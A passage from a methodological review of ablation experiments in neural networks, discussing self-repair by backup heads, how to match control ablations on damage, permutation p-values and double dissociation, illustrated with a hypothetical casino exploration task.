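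The studies also disagree about how much normalisation contributes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it, while Rushing and Nanda estimate 30%. However, Rushing and Nanda removed the outputs of heads, which often shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons between two natural values, which does not necessarily shorten it.

### Consequences for claims about exploration

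None of these studies measured exploration, so any implications for it are inferred. A component that restrains exploration might seem to do nothing when ablated, because other components compensate. The name movers show how large the hidden effect could be. If the two names were the only options, the average margins that Gong and colleagues measured would correspond to an output entropy of 0.26 nats in the intact model and 0.31 after the three name movers were ablated. Ablating the backups as well would raise it to 0.53. If nothing else had responded, losing the name movers' direct contribution would have left the two names almost equally likely, with an entropy of 0.69.

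Uneven repair can also make an ordinary component seem to have a special role. Two heads might carry the same amount of information about the payouts, but only one might have backups. Ablating the head without backups would raise the entropy much more, and a researcher could mistake the difference for evidence that this head restrains exploration.

Overshoot can reverse the direction of the result. In Pythia-1B, ablating heads that supported the right name increased the average margin by 0.23. If this happened in a gambling task, choices would become more consistent, and a researcher might conclude that the heads had been a source of random exploration. The opposite error is possible when the ablated component favoured the worse option. Suppose the component lowered the logit gap from 4 to 3. Ablating it should bring the gap back to 4, but if later components overcorrect by 1.5, the gap becomes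 2.5. Entropy then rises from 0.19 to 0.27 nats, even though the ablation removed evidence for the worse option.

Repair that varies between prompts can look like random choice. Suppose a head contributes 4 to a logit gap of 3 in favor of F, and the rest of the network repairs the loss completely on half of the prompts and not at all on the others. The ablated network chooses F 95% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second. Overall, it chooses F 61% of the time, which looks like a weak and noisy preference. Repeating prompts would expose part of the pattern, because two choices would differ 24% of the time on the same prompt but 48% of the time on two prompts picked at random. Rushing and Nanda measured large differences in repair between tokens, but no one has tested whether such differences produce this pattern in a choice task.

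A repaired margin doesn't imply a repaired distribution either, because the margin involves only two logits. In the casino with three machines, the intact logits of F, J and K are 3, 1 and 0. If an ablation and the repair that follows leave them at 3, 1 and 2, the margin between F and J is still 2, but K's probability has risen from 4% to 24% and the entropy from 0.52 to 0.83 nats. The backup name movers are a reason to take this seriously, because Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of each backup's effect on the output, measured by its squared size, lay along the difference between the two names. Almost all of what these heads change therefore doesn't affect the margin.

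Ablating a counterweight such as a copy-suppression head should often make the output more certain, so a researcher could easily mistake the head for a source of random exploration. The same mistake is possible with an entropy neuron.

### Freezing the normalisation

The simplest remedy is to freeze the normalisation at its intact values, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons. Gong and colleagues froze every normalisation step in GPT-2 Small, after checking that the recorded values reproduced the intact logits. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling had not caused most of it. Most other heads became less important than before, which made the backups easier to identify.

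In a study of exploration, comparing the entropy with and without freezing would show how much of the change comes from rescaling. The repair that Rushing and Nanda describe sharpens the output, so freezing could reveal a flattening that rescaling had offset. However, the frozen network no longer works as the real one does, and freezing also disables the entropy neurons' main effect, so a researcher should report both results.

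### Holding later components at their intact values

A researcher can also stop selected components from responding to an ablation by holding their outputs at the values from the intact run. With the name movers ablated, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups, and the margin fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response was protecting the answer. Holding eight random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so part of such a loss may not be specific to the backups.

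The method can detect responses that don't show up in a net total. In Pythia-12B, the other attention heads added a net of only 0.07 logits, but holding the selected backups fixed raised the harm by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing responses may partly cancel in the total.

Holding, however, can change more than the repair. When Gupta and colleagues held both the backups and the copy-suppression heads in Pythia-2.8B, the harm reached 1.77 logits, twice the original deficit of 0.89. If holding had only cancelled the repair, the harm would have been about equal to the deficit. In Pythia-1.4B, holding the backups changed the deficit itself, from 0.76 to 0.71, because the researchers had weakened one of the target heads rather than removing it, and it responded to the change.

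In a choice task, the held values may also still contain the target's information, because they come from a run in which the target was intact. If a later head read the payout of 37 dollars from the target in that run, holding that head preserves the payout in the ablated network. Holding every later component would leave only the target's direct effect on the logits and exclude any influence it has on exploration through other components.

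### Ablating the backups together with the target

Joint ablation removes the backups' contribution altogether, but the researcher first has to find them. Measurements on the intact model may not be enough, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component both change nothing when ablated alone. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, compares each candidate's importance before and after the target's removal:

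growth(u) = E(z_S − z_S,u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

In this formula z₀ is the intact network's vector of logits, and the subscripts show which components the researcher has ablated: the target set S, the candidate u, or both. E measures the size of a change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the output changes.
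2. Ablate the target, then ablate each candidate as well and measure the additional change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

This ranking separated the documented backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ablating each head alone scored 0.60. Other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the same backups. With 48 prompts, the procedure took about 6 seconds in GPT-2 Small and 6 minutes in Llama 3.1 8B.

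Only four of the ranking's top eight heads were documented backups, although others may also take part in the repair. In 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between a head's growth and the repair it carried was only 0.12. The method requires a target set to start from, and documented backups exist only for the name task in GPT-2 Small. The score covers the whole output distribution and doesn't require a correct answer, so a researcher could apply it to a gambling prompt. However, it would find any component that becomes more important, whatever that component does.

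Joint ablation also does more damage, which doesn't show that the researcher has found the right backups. Ablating the name movers with the documented backups left the model choosing the right name 71% of the time. Ablating the heads ranked 9th to 16th in place of those backups reduced this to 55%, although the output was much less like the one produced by removing the real backups. In a study of exploration, a large rise in entropy after a joint ablation could likewise come from losing the extra heads' unrelated functions. The researcher should therefore also ablate the backups alone, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. Logit gaps suit this comparison better than entropies, because entropy is a nonlinear function of the gap, so changes in entropy wouldn't add up even if the two losses were independent.

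### Grading the intervention

A researcher can weaken a component in steps, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers, or apply chosen doses on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues propose, instead of removing it all at once. A steady response suggests that the compensating components were responding to the signal all along, while a sudden change suggests a threshold or a breakdown in later layers. Small steps also keep the network closer to its ordinary states, where the linear law is best supported.

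Grading requires a separate run for every step and, on the dose scale, pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, which the casino can supply by swapping the two machines' payouts. Entropy's curvature is also a problem here, because equal losses of evidence produce unequal increases in entropy. If a logit gap falls from 3 to 2.25 and then to 1.5, the entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.31 and then to 0.48 nats. Even if the gap changed linearly across the steps, that wouldn't identify the component's function, because weakening a head that carries payouts could produce the same result as easily as weakening one that restrains exploration.

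## What should a control ablation be matched on?

A control ablation measures how much a network's choices change when a researcher disturbs components that have no suspected role in exploration. The comparison is fair only if the control disturbs the network about as much as the target ablation does. Removing the same number of components doesn't ensure this, because a network depends on some components far more than on others. Matching on damage is better, but it can still hide a real effect or produce a false one, depending on how the researcher measures damage.

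### Number of components

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of components, chosen at random. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* used this control to study why language models make the same mistakes as people on everyday reasoning questions. It ablated the heads most sensitive to a question's content, the heads most sensitive to its abstract structure, and the same number of random heads, with five random draws for each number of heads. Ablating content-sensitive heads made the model's answers less like people's than ablating random heads did, while ablating structure-sensitive heads had less effect than ablating random ones.

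Without the comparison to random heads, the effect of ablating the structure-sensitive heads might have looked important. The result for content-sensitive heads is less certain. They tend to lie in earlier layers, while the random heads could come from any layer, so part of the difference may be due to layer depth.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, show that matching a control on the number of layers removed can fail badly. They studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 layers of ordinary attention and 18 of linear attention, which combines information across a text with less computation. They removed all the layers of one kind and compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss, which was 7.6 in the intact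 model.

| Layers removed | Perplexity, targeted layers | Perplexity, random layers (mean of 5 trials) | Standard deviation of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (all ordinary attention) | 625 | 41,154 | 81,609 |
| 18 (all linear attention) | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 766,270 |

On average, removing random layers did much more harm than removing the targeted ones. But with six layers, the average depends almost entirely on one trial, which happened to remove layer 0, the first in the network, and raised perplexity to 204,370. In the other four trials, perplexity averaged 350, lower than the 625 for the targeted layers.

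A random set of 6 out of 24 layers includes layer 0 a quarter of the time. The chance that five such sets all miss it is 0.75⁵, or 24%, so nearly one in four repetitions of this experiment would probably have led to the opposite conclusion. Averaging the losses instead of the perplexities reduces the influence of the extreme trial and lowers the ratio between random and targeted removal from 66 to at most 2.

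Layer 0 can't explain the result for 18 layers, because it is a linear-attention layer and was in the targeted set too. The damage from removing a given number of layers can also vary widely between networks. Removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 5,400 in the hybrid model and by about 640,000 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer that also has 24 layers.

### Type, layer and activity

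Drawing the controls from the target's own layer removes differences in depth. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, did this in a network that removes noise from images. They showed it pictures in which two identical patches look different to people because of their surroundings, and measured the difference in the network's responses to the patches. Ablating 140 channels in one layer reduced this difference by 43.8% in a later layer. Ablating 500 random sets of 140 channels from the same layer reduced it by an average of 4.7%. Given the reported p-value of 0.008, only three or four of those sets could have matched the target's effect.

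The researchers had chosen the 140 channels because they responded strongly to these same pictures, which gave them an advantage over the random sets. When the researchers chose the channels using all but one picture and tested them on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%. The effect remained, but testing on the pictures used for selection had exaggerated it. The selected channels may also be more active than the average channel in their layer, in which case ablating them removes more activity than ablating a random set.

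McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) controlled for activity in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by adding an unrelated direction to its residual stream while it answered a question. In 3.8% of responses, the model wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a better answer. They found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that behaved differently on relevant and irrelevant answers, and setting these features to zero lowered the rate to 2.8%.

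They also ablated three random sets of 26 features, matched to the targets on how often and how strongly they were active. With the same prompts and random seeds, the rate was 4.2%, which did not differ significantly from 3.8%. Both kinds of ablation had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempt, so there was no sign that the targeted one had damaged its answers more generally. On 20 new prompts, ablating the target features reduced the rate by 30% to 45% from a baseline of 5.0%.

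However, McKenzie and colleagues matched the features on their activity in ordinary responses, without steering. In responses where the model corrected itself, the target features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in responses without a correction. If the control features' activity did not rise similarly, the targeted ablation removed more activity than the control ablation during that part. Researchers should therefore match components on their activity under the test conditions.

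A difference in size is unlikely to explain this result, because the targeted and random ablations moved the rate in opposite directions. In a study of exploration, both would probably raise entropy. The conclusion would depend on which raised it more, and that could be determined by a poor match in size.

Ablating two equally active components can still cause unequal damage, because later layers may use the output of one and not the other. Borobia and colleagues measured how much each layer changed the residual stream, relative to the stream's norm, and how much accuracy the model lost when they ablated that layer. They tested Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B, both hybrid models. The correlation was 0.55 in Qwen and 0.27 in Falcon, so the size of a layer's contribution accounted for about 30% of the variation in damage in Qwen and 7% in Falcon.

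### Displacement of the output

A researcher can avoid guessing how later layers use a component by measuring how far its ablation moves the output. Gong and colleagues measured this displacement as

D = Σᵢ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, vᵢ is the change in that token's logit, and v̄ is the average of vᵢ weighted by pᵢ. D is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, and it gives little weight to changes in very unlikely tokens. For small changes, D/2 approximates the KL divergence between the intact and ablated outputs.

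Two ablations can have the same displacement and opposite effects on entropy. If one ablation lowers a logit gap from 3 to 1.5 and another raises it to 4.5, D is 0.10 for both, because the formula squares the changes. But the first raises the entropy from 0.19 to 0.48 nats, and the second lowers it to 0.06. Many controls matched only on displacement could make the network more certain, and the target would then look unusually prone to flattening the output.

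Displacement may also be a poor predictor of lost ability. Borobia and colleagues measured how far ablating a layer moved the provisional prediction decoded from the network's internal state. This shift had a near-zero correlation with the loss of accuracy in both hybrid models. A shift in the final output might predict the loss better, but a researcher would have to test this in the network under study.

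### Loss of performance

The closest match is on performance. Gong and colleagues used such a match, among other controls, to test whether only the loss of the name movers reveals their backups. They repeated conditional co-ablation with other heads as the target and scored each ranking as before, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Ablated heads | Fall in the margin (logits) | Score for finding the backups |
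|---|---|---|
| The three name movers | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Random heads, matched on damage | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Random heads, not matched | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| Other heads in the same layers | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Earlier heads that suppress the wrong name | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Induction heads | 1.34 | 0.36 |

Ablating the unmatched random heads slightly improved the model's margin, and ablating the heads from the same layers did less than a third of the damage of ablating the name movers. Neither control would have shown whether damage alone could expose the backups. Ablating the heads matched on damage did show this, and so did ablating the induction heads, which did almost five times as much damage as ablating the name movers without exposing the backups.

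Gong and colleagues used a stronger control, matched on three properties at once. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads on one group of prompts and kept the 16 sets closest to the name movers in how much the margin fell, how far the output moved and the heads' average layer. On two new groups of prompts, these 16 sets scored an average of 0.397 and 0.405, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the name movers. So the size of the disturbance can't explain why ablating the name movers reveals these backups.

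Such a clear result would be harder to get in an exploration study. An ablation scores highly on this test only if it makes eight particular heads more important, and there is no reason to expect that from most damage. Raising entropy is much easier, and many unrelated ablations may do it.

Matching on performance also doesn't control for how much the ablation disturbed the network before self-repair. Ablating the name movers removed 2.52 logits of direct support, but other components replaced most of it, so the margin fell by only 0.28. A control set might lower the margin by the same amount because it contributed 0.28 logits and nothing replaced them. Both ablations would do equal damage to the final answer, but ablating the name movers removes nine times as much direct support and leaves the network in a much less ordinary state.

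### A procedure for claims about exploration

Suppose a researcher suspects that three heads restrain random exploration in the casino task. A matched-damage control could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the target heads for a reason other than their effect on entropy. For example, their activity might depend on how many rounds are left.
2. Choose a measure of damage that is not entropy, such as how often the model gives its highest logit to the better machine when only one round is left.
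3. On one group of prompts, measure the damage done by the target and by thousands of other sets with the same number of heads from similar layers. Leave the target heads out of these sets, and keep the ones closest to the target in damage.
4. On new prompts, check that the damage still matches, then measure how much each ablation changes the entropy.
5. Report where the target falls in the distribution of the control sets' effects.

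The first step matters because ablating different components has different effects, even if none of them controls exploration. If a researcher ablates every head in a model, one at a time, and picks the one whose ablation raises entropy the most, that head will probably still rank near the top on new prompts. Its high rank would only confirm that the researcher had picked an extreme head.

Suppose that ablating the target raises entropy by 0.20 nats and lowers the model's accuracy at identifying the better machine from 96% to 88% (all figures here are invented). Ablating 99 random sets of three heads lowers accuracy by one percentage point on average and raises entropy by 0.03 nats, and none of these sets raises it by as much as 0.20. The researcher then tests 99 sets that also lower accuracy to about 88%. These raise entropy by 0.15 nats on average, and 23 of them raise it by at least 0.20.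 The target's effect is exceptional only when compared with ablations that do less damage, so damage could account for it.

The same procedure works for other outcomes. A researcher using the Horizon Task could compare how much each ablation changes the difference between short and long games, which is closer to the meaning of "exploration" than entropy is.

### How many control sets are enough?

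The target's place among the control sets gives a p-value:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Here m is the number of control sets, and b is the number whose effect is at least as large as the target's. The formula assumes that, if the target is not special, its effect is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 ablations.

With three control sets, the target has a one in four chance of ranking first by luck, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, however large the target's effect. With 19 control sets the minimum is 1/20, or 0.05, and with 99 it is 1/100, or 0.01. In the casino example, the first comparison gives p = 0.01, and the second gives p = (1 + 23)/(1 + 99) = 0.24.

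Running more prompts doesn't lower this limit. It makes the estimate for each set more precise, but it can't show how much the effect varies between sets. McKenzie and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 responses for the targeted ablation, enough to measure its effect fairly well. With three random sets, however, they could not show that fewer than a quarter of comparable sets would lower the rate as much.

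With 16 matched sets, the p-value in the study of backup heads can be no lower than 1/17, or about 0.06. The name movers' score of 0.94 was about four standard deviations above the average of those sets, so a test that assumes a normal distribution would give a much smaller p-value, but that assumption is hard to check with 16 sets. The size of the difference is more informative here than the p-value.

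Testing more components makes a false result more likely. If a researcher runs independent tests on 20 components that have no special role, each at a threshold of 0.01, the chance that at least one passes is 18%. Researchers should therefore report how many components they tested and use a stricter threshold, which requires more control sets. For example, a threshold of 0.0005 for each of the 20 components would keep the overall chance of a false result below 1% but would need at least 1,999 control sets.

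### When matching on damage misleads

Matching controls on the model's loss can hide a real increase in exploration, because more random choices raise the loss by themselves. Suppose an ablation removes a restraint on exploration and halves the logit gap between two machines from 3 to 1.5. The model still ranks the machines correctly, but its probability of choosing the better one falls from 95% to 82%, so its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.20 nats. Any control with a loss of 0.20 on the same prompt must also give the better machine a probability of 82%. With only two options, it must then have the same entropy as the target ablation, so the comparison can't detect any effect.

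Matching on loss averaged over many prompts can have the opposite result. A control might leave the gap at 3 on 95% of prompts and reverse it to −3 on the other 5%. Its average loss is also 0.20 nats, but its entropy stays at 0.19 on every prompt. Compared with such controls, any target that flattens the output will seem special, even if it only carries information about payouts.

The accuracy of the highest logit avoids the first problem, because dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change which machine has the highest logit. But some damage doesn't change the ranking either. Halving all the evidence about value or lengthening the residual stream flattens the output without changing this accuracy. A researcher who matches only on accuracy would count these ablations as harmless and might mistake their effect on entropy for exploration. It is safer to report results for two sets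 of controls, one matched on accuracy and one matched on loss. If the target ablation differs from both sets, damage is a less likely explanation. If it differs only from the controls matched on accuracy, the effect could still be a general weakening of the evidence rather than exploration.

Sets of components that do as much damage as an important circuit are rare, possibly because they contain important components of their own. Gong and colleagues' search kept 16 of 5,000 sets, or about 0.3%. When they compared different heads, the second-highest score for finding the backups came from earlier heads that send information to the name movers. Ablating those heads probably disrupts some of the same processing as ablating the name movers. If a matched control works through the target's own pathway, it may reproduce a real effect on exploration, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that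 the effect was nonspecific.

Matching may also have made the 16 sets unusual in another way. They scored 0.40 on average, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while unmatched random heads scored 0.49. This is only a hint because the scores varied so much from set to set, but it is a reason to report what the matched sets contain and to include the unmatched results.

Controls matched to the target on damage may not match it on new prompts. If a researcher measures damage on only a few prompts, some sets will look more harmful than they are. Suppose ablating random sets lowers accuracy by one percentage point on average, and the researcher keeps those that appeared to lower it by eight, as the target does. If half of the variation between sets was sampling error, the selected sets will lower accuracy by only about 4.5 points on new prompts. The target, which the researcher did not choose for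 its damage, would still lower it by about eight. The controls would then be too weak, so the target would look more special than it is. Measuring damage again on new prompts reveals the problem, and using more prompts in the initial search reduces it.

**Components with no matching control.** Some components are so important that ablating any other set of the same size does far less damage. In the hybrid model, ablating the random set that included layer 0 produced a perplexity hundreds of times higher than ablating the sets without it. A researcher studying layer 0 could try to match its damage by ablating more layers in the controls, but then the number of layers would differ. Another option is to weaken layer 0 until the damage falls within the range of the controls. The result would then apply only to the weakened layer, since ablating it completely might disturb the network in a different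 way.

### Noise and random directions

Researchers can use random noise added to a layer's activity as a control, because they can always adjust its strength until it does as much damage as the target ablation. They can increase the noise in small steps and plot entropy against accuracy to see how much noise raises entropy for a given loss of accuracy. If the target ablation lies on this curve, it behaves like noise. If it lies well above the curve, it raises entropy more than noise does for the same loss of accuracy.

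However, adding noise can also raise entropy by shrinking the existing logits. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the stream, so adding noise of the same length makes the total about 1.41 times as long. If the noise is added just before the final normalisation, the existing logits shrink by that factor. A logit gap of 3 becomes 2.1, and the entropy rises from 0.19 to 0.34 nats, even before counting any error the noise adds to the logits. The curve may then set too high a standard for an ablation that barely changes the stream's length. Freezing the normalisation shows how much of the entropy rise comes from this shrinkage.

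Adding new noise on every run also makes choices vary between runs, so the researcher should calculate the entropy of each run and then average the results, as with resample ablation.

The usual control for removing a single direction from the residual stream is to remove a random direction instead. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy used this control in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) to study when language models agree to fetch a web page for a harmful request. They removed a target direction related to the requested action and, in a separate run, a random direction perpendicular to it. They compared the two on the same requests, none of which they had used to find the target direction. In four of the seven models, removing the target direction changed how often the model fetched the page more than removing the random direction did.

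Two directions of the same length need not carry the same amount of activity. Removing a direction d from a state x gives

x′ = x − (d · x)d

so the size of the change depends on how much of x lies along d. In a stream of 8,192 numbers with a length of 100, a random direction typically carries activity with a length of about 1.1. A direction chosen because it distinguishes two kinds of prompt might carry 20. Removing the target would then change the stream about 18 times as much as removing the random direction, and the target's larger effect would prove little.

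The researcher can correct this by moving the state a distance of 20 along the random direction. The match is still imperfect, because removing the target shortens the stream from 100 to 98, while the random shift typically lengthens it to 102. The final normalisation then raises the logits slightly after the removal and lowers them slightly after the random shift. Most random directions may also have little effect on later layers, since ordinary activity varies mainly along a smaller number of directions. A more demanding control uses directions given by the differences between the network's states on pairs of unrelated prompts.

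Any of these controls can fail by being too strong. If a random disturbance already makes the model choose each machine half the time, the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats, and no target ablation can produce a higher value. The target and the control will then look the same whether or not the target has a special role, so their similarity should not count as evidence against such a role.

A similar problem affected the accuracy scores in the hybrid model. The intact model averaged 48% over five tests. The average fell to 20% both when Borobia and colleagues removed all the linear-attention layers and when they removed 18 random layers. On a four-option test, the model without linear attention scored 25%, the same as guessing. Scores this low have little room to fall further, so their similarity doesn't show that the two ablations did equal damage. Perplexity differed between them by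 a factor of more than six.

The researcher can fix this by weakening both interventions until the control leaves the output between its intact state and its limit. Suppose that at full strength the target and control ablations both raise the entropy from 0.19 to 0.68 nats, but at a quarter of that strength the target ablation raises it to 0.45 and the control to 0.22. The weaker interventions show a difference that was hidden at full strength. The researcher still has to check whether the two do equal damage at the lower strength, because the target may carry more of the evidence about the payouts.

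## What can performance on other tasks rule out?

In an off-task check, a researcher keeps the target component ablated and tests the network on tasks that don't call for exploration, such as arithmetic, recalling facts or predicting ordinary text. If the network performs as well as before, broad damage is unlikely to be the reason for its noisier choices, though the network may still have lost the ability to value the options. If it performs worse, the same damage could also have made its choices noisier, so increased exploration isn't needed to explain them.

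If ablating a head also worsens performance on other tasks, such as arithmetic, the exploration hypothesis could still be true, since one head could both restrain exploration and help with arithmetic. But the noisier choices then give the hypothesis little support, unless the researcher can show that the losses on other tasks are too small to account for them.

### Components that serve many tasks

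Components that matter for one task often matter just as much for others. Li and Subramani tested this in their circuit study, which covered six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, indirect object identification (the name task), answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering easy and hard science questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The procedure for each task was as follows:

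1. For each of 1,000 prompts, estimate how much every attention head and MLP block contributes to the right answer, and keep the top 10%.
2. Form the task's circuit from the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.
3. Ablate the circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new prompts.
4. Ablate a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and measure accuracy again.
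5. Ablate the circuits of the other five tasks, one at a time, and measure accuracy on the original task.

The researchers compared the circuit with the random set by its necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / intact accuracy

They compared it with the other tasks' circuits by the specificity gap, the extra accuracy lost when they ablated the task's own circuit.

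In an invented example, a model gets every addition right before ablation. Its addition accuracy falls to 75% after random ablation, 20% after ablating the addition circuit, and 25% on average after ablating the other circuits. The necessity is 0.55, so the addition circuit looks important for addition. But the specificity gap is only 5 percentage points, because ablating the other circuits lowers accuracy almost as much.

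Li and Subramani estimated the components' contributions with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both use gradients to estimate how the answer would change if a component's activity came from an altered prompt. They also repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

| Units | Method | Median share of a prompt's important units that belong to the task's circuit | Average necessity | Average specificity gap (points) |
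|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The specificity gaps for heads and blocks were small. The RelP average of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points, while the other three models had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt, so they describe the whole task less well.

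The circuits also depended on the method. For heads and blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The overlap between the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher looking for an "exploration circuit" might therefore find quite different components with each method.

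Beating a random control isn't enough to show that a head controls exploration. One head in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 3B belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. At the last position in the prompt, it gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the name task. In the casino prompt, such a head might well attend to the payouts. Ablating it could make choices noisier, and a researcher who tested only gambling might call it an exploration head.

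The study is less informative about single heads than about large circuits. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the top 10% of components included all 28 MLP blocks. A random set from outside that circuit would contain no MLP blocks, so the control can't have matched it fully. Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin almost any ability, which makes a small specificity gap less surprising.

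Smaller sets of components can be more specific, and the addition circuit was specific in most models when it included only the top 1% of components. In a separate test, Li and Subramani ablated the components of the addition circuit that weren't in another task's circuit. This removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. None of the six tasks involved several steps, so the results may not carry over to a gambling task with many rounds.

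### Single and double dissociation

When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) looked for this pattern by masking 384 attention heads in Aya-23 8B, one at a time, and asking the model the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Heads that affected the score in only one language counted as specific to that language. Using the same questions controls for content but not for how difficult each language is for the model. If its Hindi answers are less robust, masking a generally useful head could change only the Hindi score.

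Neuropsychologists identified this problem long ago. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes Karl Lashley's 1930 work on rats. Lesions covering more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, regardless of their location. The habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. A 30% lesion anywhere in the cortex would therefore produce a single dissociation, disrupting the complex maze habit but sparing the simpler one.

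In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber applied this point to temporal lobe damage, which impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight. He argued that even if touch was unimpaired, sight might be more vulnerable to such damage. A lesion elsewhere that impaired touch but spared sight would be better evidence. Teuber called the combination of these two opposite patterns a double dissociation.

Two patients with memory impairments are a well-known example. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Researchers had believed that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory, and KF's case was strong evidence against this.

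As Davies explains, Tim Shallice warned in his 1988 book that general damage can impair a harder task first, a result he called a resource artefact. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones need not have separate systems for the two, because rare words are more demanding. Shallice also lists differences in resources as a possible source of error in inferences from single patients in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (2011).

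Some apparent double dissociations are resource artefacts too. Suppose that ablating component A leaves a network with 95% accuracy in arithmetic and 75% in choosing the better machine, while ablating component B leaves it with 50% and 60%. The first network does better at arithmetic than at choosing machines, and the second does the reverse. But the second does worse than the first on both tasks, so ablating B may just have done more damage of the same kind.

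Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients on each task. If ablation leaves network A's performance at 95% in arithmetic and 65% in gambling, and network B's at 70% and 90%, each network does better than the other on one task. Different amounts of damage to a single resource can't produce this result, as long as more damage never improves performance on either task. Self-repair can violate that condition in a language model, because some ablations improve the answer.

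### Do double dissociations require separate modules?

Chater argued that double dissociations can occur in a fully distributed system, which has no separable parts for different tasks. In *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) reported apparent double dissociations in a neural network.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria found that some results of this kind depend on the network being small. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items, which followed consistent rules, and 20 irregular ones. Half the items of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other half. When he removed connections at random, regular items generally survived more damage than irregular ones of the same frequency, and frequent items survived more than rare ones. Removing hidden units or shrinking all the weights had a similar effect.

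Networks with few hidden units behaved less predictably. With 30 units, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the output's total input, so removing one could shift the answer in either direction. This can create a double dissociation by accident. These became single dissociations as the networks grew, but Bullinaria found that avoiding accidental double dissociations could take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

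A language model's size only partly protects it from this problem, because a few components can dominate a particular answer. In GPT-2 Small, the three name movers directly supplied almost all of the margin between the two names.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports a double dissociation that arose in a different way. The network read 40 words by converting spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. Damaging the connections from the spelling units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Damaging the connections to a group of units that refined the meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, which had more features of meaning and relied more on that refinement. Both parts of the network helped it read both kinds of word. Bullinaria considers these results compatible with his own and sees disagreement only about whether to call the two damaged locations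 modules.

Ablating two heads of a language model separately could produce a double dissociation between gambling and arithmetic even if both heads contribute to both tasks. Chater concludes that, as an abstract principle, double dissociation can't reliably reveal a system's structure. Davies defends using it as evidence for whichever explanation fits best, but not as proof. In an ablation study, a double dissociation would be evidence against the explanation that the two ablations differ only in how much damage they do, but it wouldn't show that either head controls exploration.

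A detailed pattern of errors doesn't prove that a lesion was specific either, because noise that doesn't target any particular function can produce one. In the picture-naming study by Yang and colleagues, noise in a single layer could reproduce the proportions of all seven response types for 79.5% of 278 people with aphasia, a language impairment. Confining the noise to units that were especially active during picture naming changed the rate of close matches by only about one percentage point. The researchers had many chances to find a match, though, because they searched 4,000 combinations of layer and noise settings, with 50 random seeds for each.

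### Why easy tasks hide damage

Suppose an ablation halves every logit gap in a network. On an easy arithmetic question with two possible answers, the gap falls from 8 to 4, and the probability of the right answer falls from 99.97% to 98%. On a difficult casino prompt, the gap falls from 1 to 0.5, and the probability of choosing the better machine falls from 73% to 62%. The damage can seem specific to gambling because the probability falls much more on the casino prompt, even though the ablation halved both gaps.

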